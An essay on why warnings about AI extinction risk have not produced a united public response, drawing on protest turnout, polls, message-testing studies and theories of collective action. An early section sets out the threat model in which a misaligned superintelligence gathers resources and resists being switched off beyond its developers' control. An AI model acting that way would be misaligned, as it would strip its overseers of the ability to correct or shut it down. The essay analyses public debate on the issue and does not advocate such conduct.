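# Why warnings about AI risk have not produced a united public response

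## The gap between the stated danger and the public response

In 2023, warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe spread from specialist circles to the general news. Since then, several scientists who laid the field's foundations and the heads of some companies building the most capable systems have said publicly that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity, a possibility that writers on the subject call extinction risk. Campaign groups have formed around the issue, a bestselling book has argued that the risk is real, and most poll respondents say it worries them.

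The public response looks small compared with the stated danger. Marches about extinction risk draw between a few dozen and a few hundred people, in cities where other causes have drawn much larger crowds. No government has ordered a halt. People who share the worry ask for different things, from a worldwide ban to citizens' assemblies to stricter rules for companies. The response seems to lack mobilisation, which means turning concern into collective acts that others can see and count, such as marches, petitions, letters to representatives, strikes and votes. Observers disagree about why, and each explanation would lead campaigners to spend their time and money differently.

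### What the warnings claim

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The fear concerns what may follow them, superintelligence, which is an AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. The argument is roughly that developers train such a system instead of writing its aims line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what aims the training has produced. A system whose aims differ from human ones would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any aim. If it were also more capable than its developers, they could not correct the mistake afterwards.

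The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for over two decades, calls the AI companies' race to superintelligence "a path likely to end in human extinction". Two of its researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, state their thesis in the title of their bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, they say they do not mean the title as hyperbole.

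Two further beliefs make the matter urgent for people who hold this view. The first is that little time remains. In an interview carried by Yeni Şafak in November 2026, a 33-year-old marcher in London said experts were warning of superintelligence "within as little as one or two years", though he conceded that this sounded like science fiction. The second is that nobody can safely slow down alone. At a rally in San Francisco the same month, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, told a reporter that if only Anthropic slowed, OpenAI would gain the lead, and if only the United States slowed, China would, according to *«Stop The AI Race»* on the Greek news site enikos.gr. Campaigners therefore usually demand a pause, which means halting the training of more capable frontier AI, usually by treaty, until agreed safety conditions are met.

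Many people reject one or more of these steps. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, cites several surveys in which both experts and the general public judged catastrophic outcomes unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty thinks it unlikely and may still want a treaty. But an unlikely catastrophe motivates people less than the near-certain one in the book's title, and many who work on AI policy would in any case start with present-day harms, meaning damage that people already attribute to AI or expect soon: job loss, harm to children, bias, surveillance and the local effects of data centres.

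### What a united response would consist of

Complaints that the public has failed to unite confuse three things. People share a diagnosis when they agree about what is wrong. They share a demand when they ask for the same remedy, whatever their reasons. They act jointly when they gather, strike or vote on the issue in countable numbers. A movement can have any one of these without the others, and the public response to AI already includes an example of each.

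The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 expressed agreement about the danger but made no demand, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and keep building AI. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 demanded a prohibition. Its signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, and it is hard to believe that they agreed on what the problem was. In February 2026, campaigners on extinction risk and campaigners on present-day harms marched through London together, without much agreement on either the problem or what to demand.

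A poll can show that people agree on the problem and, if carefully worded, that they want the same thing done about it, but showing that they acted together requires evidence of what they did.

### The record of public action

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced such a pause. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, released the extinction statement, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed it with Bengio and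 the company heads.

The Future of Life Institute released the superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement later passed 100,000 signatures. Employees of AI companies published their own letter in July 2026. By October 2026, even leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

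Marching takes more time than signing a statement and can be embarrassing, and fewer people do it, by a factor of a hundred or more. The main organiser in Europe is PauseAI, a group that began in 2023 with the pause as its central demand. Its protest in London in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people. The joint march of February 2026 drew about 300 at its peak, or 500 over the whole day by one organiser's count, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI's membership has spread faster than attendance at its protests has grown. By early October 2026 it was a confederation of groups in 17 countries. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports about 100 volunteer sign-ups a week after the first of that summer's AI incidents, double the earlier rate, and 681 in one week of September. Pull the Plug, a newer British group that favours direct action and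 helped to organise the February march, had about 300 members.

Protesters have held a separate series of marches under the banner "Stop the AI Race" in San Francisco, where several of the companies have offices. On Saturday 11 July 2026, a crowd walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a picture report for the local news site Mission Local, put the crowd at "hundreds". On 17 September, dozens took a similar route and went on to City Hall, where they urged the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. They also called for a pause and a global treaty, and urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. The protest was small beside the technology conference it passed, which had brought around 43,000 people to the city and included the heads of both companies among its speakers (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and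 Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026).

On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI again to ask the American and Chinese leaders, who were due to meet the following week, for a treaty against superintelligence. Organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities for that occasion. On 21 November hundreds joined a march organised by Pause AI UK from near the BBC's London office to Downing Street. Anews reported placards such as "AI is an extinction threat" and "Just don't build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI of roughly human ability in all areas).

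These figures show no clear trend. Turnout in London grew from dozens to hundreds within a year and then seems to have levelled off. In San Francisco it went from hundreds to dozens to 150, although the September march fell on a Thursday and the November one competed with rallies elsewhere. Reporters who write "hundreds" have not counted heads, so a rise or fall of a third could go unnoticed. The largest turnout claimed for any of these marches is 500, in February 2026. No march against frontier AI seems to have exceeded that by December 2026, though the press could have missed a local event.

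Some campaigners have concluded that small marches do harm. Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington for an international ban on superintelligence, but it will set a date only when 100,000 have pledged. The campaign explains on the book's web page that marches "can send the wrong message if they're small". On 31 May 2026 it had 1,056 pledges, about one per cent of the target. The page also listed 1,896 people who had asked to be notified of the march.

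There have been larger collective actions over AI, but they were not about extinction. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) track them. In January and February 2026, 15,000 nurses went on strike in New York with AI as one of their issues, and they won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time. Members of Equity, the British actors' union, voted by 99% to refuse digital scanning on set. Residents fought data centres in Virginia, Oklahoma, Georgia and Buckinghamshire, and the government withdrew planning permission in Buckinghamshire. A century-old countryside charity in Scotland that took up the data-centre issue said its list of supporters had grown from 400 to 4,000, according to *Pull the plug*. These numbers don't show how many people have mobilised about AI, because the nurses had other grievances and people who object to a data centre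 may not object to AI itself. Still, they make it hard to argue that the public will not act on AI at all.

### Concern and salience in the polls

Concern about AI is easy to document, but politicians respond more to salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among the problems they think important. A person can be sincerely worried about AI and still rank it tenth.

The latest American data on concern come from three surveys from the autumn of 2026: one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and one by Reuters and Ipsos, which CNA covered in *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) covers Britain. The most useful evidence on salience is older and comes from a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit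 that tries to raise public attention to AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, draw on that survey.

| Survey | Sample and date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA | US registered voters, six days to 5 October 2026 | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% said it could |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults, published October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
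| Quinnipiac University Poll | US, released 30 September 2026 | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| King's College London | 2,055 UK adults, June 2026 | Whether AI has more risks or more benefits | 52% more risks, 34% more benefits |
| Seismic, in Trippenbach and colleagues | About 2,000 people in each of the US, UK, France, Germany and Poland, June 2025 | How important a problem the use of AI is, beside other problems | Below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others |

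The first four results measure different things, although they look alike. A respondent who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about schoolwork or electricity bills. One who says that AI *could* get out of control may still consider that unlikely. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the survey literature, warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and that people's opinions on a subject do not translate directly into action.

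High ratings of importance need the same caution, because people can rate everything as important, including issues that aren't salient to them. About eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC survey called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth. A ranking makes people choose between issues, and AI came out low in the only ranking in the table.

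Even among worries about AI, extinction seldom ranks first. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% saw a possible risk to humankind. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said his university's results showed that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

General unease about AI has grown. Fox News found 66% of registered voters concerned about AI, up from 56% in 2023. The share of Britons who see more risks than benefits rose four points between October 2023 and June 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Some of this unease predates the year's incidents. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University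 Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* had already found more concern than excitement. The belief that AI might escape control has changed much less. Reuters/Ipsos had asked the same question in August 2025 and found roughly the same share.

One claimed trend would change this picture if it held. A 2026 post credits Seismic with finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%, but Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that such concern was holding steady at around 60%. Their figure is weak evidence of steadiness because it summarizes several polls that did not all ask the same question, including a British government survey from 2023 and Seismic's own from 2025. Showing a fall would require asking comparable samples the same question at two different times, and the June 2025 fieldwork supplies only one of those results. A change of wording between two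 polls could produce a 31-point gap even if nobody changed their mind.

The repeated Reuters/Ipsos question is the closest thing to a proper test, and its results make a fall of nearly half unlikely among American voters between August 2025 and October 2026. They don't rule one out in France or Poland, or over some earlier period. Until someone sets out the two readings behind the 67 and 36 figures, the conflict remains unresolved, and neither the fall nor the steady 60% is firm enough to base an argument on.

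Salience is the more serious gap in the evidence, because Seismic's ranking predates the events of 2026 and AI may well rank higher now. Reuters described AI as a significant campaign issue before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll that WSHU covered in *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), about seven in ten voters said they would be more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI. However, because the question itself raised AI, the result shows which side voters take on the issue but gives little evidence of whether they would have raised it themselves. Nearly three-quarters of the same voters opposed a data centre in their own community, so some of AI's new prominence in politics is about land, noise and electricity.

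Unprompted internet searches are another indication of public interest, at least up to 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through all the open letters and summits, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked a chatbot to a teenager's suicide. Seismic was more hopeful in its press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which described concern as on the edge of breaking through to the mainstream and named five groups close to civic action. Seismic exists to bring about that breakthrough, which is a reason to give more weight to its own ranking, since the ranking is less favorable to that hopeful account.

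*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a broad joint statement of demands from campaigners, comes with a March 2026 survey of 1,004 likely American voters, 69% of whom wanted superintelligence prohibited for now. But agreeing with a proposal in a survey requires nothing further of respondents, and it does not make them a constituency, a group of voters that politicians can identify and expect to remember an issue at an election. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when salience is low, elites and institutions settle policy more than any popular mandate does.

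### Four explanations

The first explanation is that warnings about AI are framed badly. A frame is how a message presents what is wrong, who is to blame and what should be done. On this view, talk of extinction scares people away or sounds like fantasy to them, but talk of jobs and children would move them.

A second group of writers thinks that people are already concerned but not organised, so each worried person waits for others who are also waiting.

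Others argue that people who agree about the main danger spend their effort on disputes over minor issues, so the public never hears a shared demand.

The last explanation, and the least comfortable for campaigners, is that many people do not find the case for urgency convincing. If that is right, the small marches reflect that judgement, and better slogans or more organisers would not change many minds.

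## The view that warnings of extinction are the wrong message

Campaigners for a pause usually begin by saying that superintelligence could kill everyone. Some people who share that fear think almost any other opening would be better. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, argues this. Its author, a technology founder, does not dispute the danger and wants others to keep working on it.

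On this view, even a campaigner who cares only about extinction should first talk about more immediate concerns. Most of the people a campaign has yet to reach have no special interest in AI and will listen to a campaigner for only a few seconds. An opening sentence about the end of humanity sounds to them like a film, so they stop listening before the campaigner asks for anything. But they already worry about their jobs, their electricity bills and what chatbots say to their children. The rules they might demand on those subjects, such as independent testing before a company releases a model, overlap with rules that would help prevent extinction.

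Most of the evidence comes from two groups. Trippenbach and colleagues proposed a psychological explanation and tested messages on Americans. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in Britain.

### Why extinction may be hard to take in

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people manage the fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In a typical experiment, researchers ask some participants to write about their own death and others to write about another unpleasant subject, then compare how harshly the two groups judge a critic of their country. Early studies found that people judged the critic more harshly after thinking about death. By extension, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone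 Dies* would attract people's attention but then lead them to dismiss the warning defensively.

This is the weakest part of their case. In 2022 the Many Labs 4 project, in which 17 laboratories tested about 1,550 people, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results, even where the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory have disputed the analysis. Even if the effect is real, it could either hinder or help a public response to AI risk. The theory predicts that a reminder of death makes people defend what they already believe, so someone who already believes that technology companies are reckless might respond by joining a march. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

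The claim that people tend to underestimate exponential growth is better supported. Something that doubles every four months is eight times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three. A person who extends the first year's increase in a straight line expects it to be only 22 times as large after three years. Psychologists have found this error repeatedly since the 1970s, even among highly educated people who know about it. The error matters because many warnings assume that AI will speed up its own development, and people who expect linear growth find it absurd that a useful assistant could become an uncontrollable system within months.

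Explaining how people misjudge exponential growth seems to help, though. In experiments during the Covid-19 pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans became more supportive of social distancing after being warned about this error. The error explains disbelief in warnings about AI only if AI's abilities really will grow exponentially, and a listener can doubt that forecast without making a mistake in arithmetic.

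The remaining barrier is that nobody has any personal experience of an AI takeover. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. This finding about memory is solid, and a 1997 review of many experiments supports it, but remembering a word better is very different from turning up at a protest. Trippenbach and colleagues add that films have supplied images of machine takeover, but that these images lead people to associate the idea with superhero villains.

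PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* also describes scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a large number of victims than about a small one. In an American survey of the early 1990s, people offered about as much money to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000. Later surveys have often found that the number makes some difference, but rarely a proportionate one. PauseAI points out that a 1% chance of losing eight billion people should weigh as much as the certain death of 80 million, but that hardly anyone feels this way. Campaigners who warn that everyone could die, rather than millions, may therefore motivate people little more and lose some credibility.

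Even PauseAI, whose central message is the warning of extinction, agrees that the message is hard to believe and hard to act on. Its page also lists the powerlessness people feel once they accept it, and the long record of failed predictions that the world would end. Those failures are a fair reason for a newcomer to be sceptical, rather than a bias, until someone explains why this prediction is different.

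### The American message test

People may respond badly to warnings of extinction for some other reason, so comparing those warnings directly with other messages is more useful than a theory. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (their term for extinction risk), inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

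They used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four randomly picked messages at a time and marked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each message came up about three times per person and about 3,500 times in all. The method prevents people from giving everything high marks, as they tend to do when they rate items one at a time.

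Suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose as follows. Each message's score is its number of "best" choices minus its number of "worst" choices, divided by ten.

| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

These invented scores will always add up to zero, because everyone who picks a best message also has to pick a worst one. Some message must come last, whether every message would get people to protest or none would. The scores also don't measure how strongly people feel. The one person in the example who chose extinction might organise a march, while the five who chose jobs might do nothing.

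In the real test, messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. The messages about children all scored about equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Older people, especially those over 65 with adult children, responded most strongly to the messages about both jobs and children. People without children also ranked the messages about children second.

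The paper's abstract calls extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Fourth is still a poor result, but a campaign that recruits mainly among students has less reason to worry about the theme's weakness.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, in which the speaker says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that themes generally mattered more than how a message presented them, so better wording might lift extinction off the bottom of the ranking but probably not to the top.

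The result for weapons supports the same conclusion. Few Americans have lived through an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, yet messages about one did better than messages about extinction. The paper attributes this to current worries about global security. Alternatively, people may respond to mass death when they can picture how it would happen. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment consistent with this explanation. The most compelling story in the experiment featured an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although that story was hypothetical and the others came from news reports. If vividness explains the difference, campaigners could keep warning about catastrophe but describe it more concretely.

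### The British trial

Best-worst scaling makes people compare messages side by side, which they rarely do in everyday life. Social Change Lab planned a different method, described in its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support projects. The researchers would randomly assign people to read about different harms, then compare the groups on what they say they would do and what they do when offered something like a petition. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups should come from the argument they read.

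The trial tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults in March 2026, or roughly 300 readers per argument if each person read one. A writer from the Lab summarises the results in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, although people mention them most when unprompted, and extinction came last.

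The scores in circulation come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. They range from 100 for environmental harms to 14 for extinction, with jobs at 58 and damage to relationships at 38. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab set its strongest argument at that value and scaled the others against it. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. Scores of 100 and 14 could correspond to 40% and 6% of readers, or to 40% and 35% if the Lab measured each argument's effect against a group that read nothing. Campaigners would need very different advice in those two cases.

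By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a petition for AI regulation. The trial is therefore better evidence of behaviour than the American test, which recorded none. But the figure combines all participants, so it does not show whether readers of the extinction argument signed less often than the others. Signing a petition at the end of an online study also takes far less effort than giving up a Saturday.

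Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action. Fear and anxiety mattered less, which counts against a campaign built on fear. But the researchers randomly assigned arguments, not emotions, so people who were already inclined to act may simply have been angrier. Warnings of extinction can also provoke anger. Company leaders have signed a statement that their products might kill everyone and have kept building them, which seems a fair reason for anger, and the marchers who stop outside OpenAI's offices are evidently angry about it.

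The two studies had similar findings on extinction but different ones on jobs, largely because they offered different choices. The American test had no environmental theme that could have beaten jobs. The Lab's list had no separate argument about children, the theme that came second in America. Country and date may also matter, because Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and living costs had made Americans especially sensitive about work.

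Another reason is that worry about AI does not always lead to political action. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) reports a survey in which seven in ten Britons were worried about AI's economic effects and six in ten expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. People with these worries will probably find a message about jobs compelling, as the American respondents did. But participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A data centre, by contrast, is clearly the result of someone else's decision.

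Other research partly supports the environmental result. In an online experiment, Brodeur found that negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. The messages had almost the same effect whether they came from a scientist or a journalist. If that holds for other subjects, campaigners may gain less than they expect from relying on the reputations of famous scientists.

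These researchers all have some involvement in the issues they study. The American paper has two authors from the Seismic Foundation, one from Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns, and one from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Social Change Lab's founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, and its director used to run policy and advocacy at Oxfam. The Lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Its writer says in Truthout that the findings should "concentrate the minds" of climate organisers and their funders.

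Those ties may have influenced the Lab's finding that the environment is the best argument against AI. The Lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. But it also wrote the 11 arguments, and a researcher who knows climate campaigning well may write a better paragraph about water than about superintelligence. Two teams with different interests both found that extinction ranked last, which is more persuasive than either result alone.

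### Marches and data centres

Supporters of this view say that events outside the surveys confirm it. About 300 people joined the London march of February 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that, at around the same time, a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The author says this contrast shows the British trial's finding in people's behaviour.

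Opposition to data centres is large. According to Truthout, a 2026 Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans would oppose one in their area, against 53% for a nuclear power station. Seattle adopted a moratorium after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails, and over 500 organisations from 47 states have joined a national coalition. The LessWrong author counts more than 800 local groups in 49 states, a number that more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. The same author says that opposition stalled $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the following quarter.

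But the Seattle emails are more comparable to a petition than to a march. The superintelligence statement, which warns of extinction, has more than 100,000 signatures, more than the number of emails in Seattle, where some residents presumably sent several. The London march was also not purely a protest about extinction. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) carried a statement in which the organisers asked for binding citizens' assemblies and stronger safeguards as well as a global pause. If a turnout of 300 is disappointing, it reflects partly on the broader message that critics recommend.

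The local campaigns still have an advantage, because they drew their signatures from a single town or city, while the worldwide statement was open to anyone with an internet connection. They also got what they asked for, though it is unclear how much of that success was due to their message.

Opponents of data centres won one of their clearest victories in Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people where Meta wanted to build a data centre that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Residents put up posters and organised a petition, and days before the council voted, 20 Extinction Rebellion activists occupied the public hall of the council building. The council approved the project anyway. But the Dutch state owned part of the land, and the opponents' allies in The Hague had been pressing ministers to use that leverage.

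Twenty people is fewer than PauseAI brought out in London in 2025. But the campaigners in Zeewolde had a named company to oppose, a date for the vote and a landowner that could refuse to sell. People who march against superintelligence have no upcoming vote to influence, and no mayor or minister can grant a worldwide treaty alone. Truthout similarly says that planning applications, zoning decisions and water permits give people something to organise around. If that is why data-centre campaigns do well, campaigns about extinction could keep their subject but target smaller decisions made by people they can reach.

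### The few people who do respond

Both studies measure how the average person responds, but people who march are unusual. Greater London has about nine million inhabitants, so 300 marchers amount to one in 30,000. A survey of 1,063 or 3,467 people will probably not include anyone like that. A message could have little effect on almost everyone, score last in every test and still be the best way to find the few people who will give up their weekends for years.

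Trippenbach and colleagues come close to conceding this in a footnote, where they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and others in their field to act. They conclude that such people are unusual. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to expect the same message to work on everybody. But these people founded the organisations, and a leaflet about electricity bills probably would not have recruited them.

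A small number of supporters can also matter if they hold office. ControlAI, a British campaign group that warns of extinction, says that more than 100 members of the UK Parliament from several parties support its call for stronger safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. The LessWrong author credits this to a staff of three and exempts such work from the criticism. Politicians in private meetings spend far longer on the argument than passers-by do, and it may need that time to persuade people. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants read about catastrophic risks from AI for three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read an argument tend to report that it moved them, so the true effect is probably smaller, but the result doesn't fit the idea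 that the public stops listening when catastrophe is mentioned.

Warnings of extinction also don't seem to reduce concern about immediate harms, according to experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. A campaign can use both messages with different audiences, as long as it accepts that some people will see both and compare them.

### From local harms to limits on frontier AI

The advice to begin with jobs, children or water assumes that people who become concerned about AI for those reasons will go on to support measures against extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues describe how this might happen. A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot leads to demands for action, and a legislature responds with mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Those rules are then already in place when a more dangerous model appears.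 They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged over time into a single policy area called the environment.

The LessWrong author gives a British precedent for a narrow grievance leading to a broad law. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father blamed Instagram for showing her harmful content, and a coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament eventually passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content that harmed her, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

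This is a real example, but it falls well short of a pause. The act requires companies to protect users from what a product shows them, but a system that escaped its developers' control would also endanger people who had never used it. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the process could stall at age limits for chatbots or parental controls, which would calm the public without building the capacity to deal with worse harms. The LessWrong author says that the claim that the two sets of rules overlap is the least proven in the argument.

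In the Quinnipiac poll, at least four in ten voters must both want stricter guardrails and oppose a local data centre, because the majorities for each view were so large. But "stricter guardrails" could mean many different things, and these voters may have formed the two views separately.

The local victories have not yet added up to a wider demand either. A writer from Social Change Lab observed in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that earlier successes against AI remained scattered and dealt with specific harms, not the larger risks. The coalition against data centres has since connected many local groups, but only on that issue. Stopping enough data centres would slow frontier AI whatever the protesters' motives, because developers need the computing power. But a company that loses in one town can often build in another, and it can answer the usual complaints by recycling its water and paying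 for its own power station. Neighbours who objected to their bills would then have no reason to keep objecting, whatever the company trained there. Campaigners who had recruited them without mentioning extinction would have to raise it then, and the neighbours might reasonably ask why they had not heard about it before.

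## The view that concern is widespread but unorganised

Some campaigners think the search for a better message is a distraction. Most people already tell pollsters that AI worries them, so they need an organisation that asks them to act at the same time and then shows politicians how many did. Social Change Lab's analysis in Waging Nonviolence says a successful movement needs a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political system that is open to change, as well as grievances, which are the only one of the five that opinion polls measure.

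### Why a worried person stays at home

As a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, Benjamin Schmidt, who helps to lead PauseAI in Germany, thought superintelligence was at least 50 years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they couldn't control and that, if somebody did, other people would deal with it. He has since given up a doctorate to campaign, according to the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026).

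His old assumption is common, and the economist Mancur Olson explained its consequences in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing. Each person therefore gains most by leaving the work to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody does it. This collective action problem can stop a large group from acting even when all its members want the same thing.

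Some invented figures show how weak the private motive to march is. Suppose one extra marcher has a 1 in 100 million chance of making the difference between extinction and survival, and values their own survival at £1 million. Marching is then worth 1p to them (£1 million divided by 100 million). If the train fare and the lost afternoon cost them £40, the chance would have to be 4,000 times higher, or 1 in 25,000, for them to break even. Even if they valued their survival at £10 million, marching would be worth only 10p to them.

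The result is very different if the marcher counts everyone else. Eight billion lives multiplied by a 1 in 100 million chance is 80 lives saved in expectation, which is the average if the gamble could be repeated many times. Hardly anyone could do more good with £40 and an afternoon. In 2007, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan made a similar argument about voting. An election affects so many people that even a tiny chance of deciding it can justify voting, provided the voter cares a little about others.

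Olson's argument therefore explains why purely self-interested people stay at home, but not why altruists do. A campaigner who tells people that AI could kill *them* appeals to the motive worth 1p. An altruist who stays at home may think the real chance is far below 1 in 100 million, or may not feel the difference between one life and 80. They may also think, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that a small march can do harm, and so might expect it to lead to deaths. Others believe they can do more good by writing to a politician or working on the technical problem. These people aren't leaving the work to others, and the way to persuade them is with evidence that marching works.

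Olson thought that large groups usually had to offer their members something extra, such as the insurance and legal help that trade unions provide. The New York nurses who went on strike already had a union, with dues, meetings and a contract to negotiate, so they could add AI to their demands. People who worry about extinction from AI have no similar organisation to join at work.

### Waiting for others to go first

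Someone who would join a march of thousands may not want to be one of twelve people outside an office. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this in 1978. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before they will join too. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts alone. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, and with two people marching, so does the person with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 are marching.

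If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first marcher still sets off, but nobody is willing to be second, so turnout drops from 100 to one.

The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a pollster would find the two groups almost identical. But a reporter who saw only the marches would conclude that one group cared deeply and the other didn't. This is a good reason not to treat a march of 300 as a count of worried people. It also suggests that a few dozen people willing to protest before anyone else joins them could matter more than another rise in general concern.

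With suitable thresholds, however, the model can explain any turnout, and nobody appears to have measured people's thresholds for marching about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's pledge to march in Washington is close to a test. The march will go ahead only with 100,000 pledges, so someone with a threshold of 50,000 can sign up today without risking a small crowd. The pledge should therefore attract people who are held back mainly by that risk, but by the end of May 2026 it had reached only about one per cent of its target. This suggests that many people have other reasons for staying at home, although the test isn't a clean one, because most Americans have probably never heard of the pledge and many live a long way from Washington.

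The economist Timur Kuran described a different obstacle in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for people hiding an opinion because voicing it seems risky. Their silence misleads others who privately agree with them about how common the opinion is. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Once a few people had spoken out safely, others discovered how many agreed with them.

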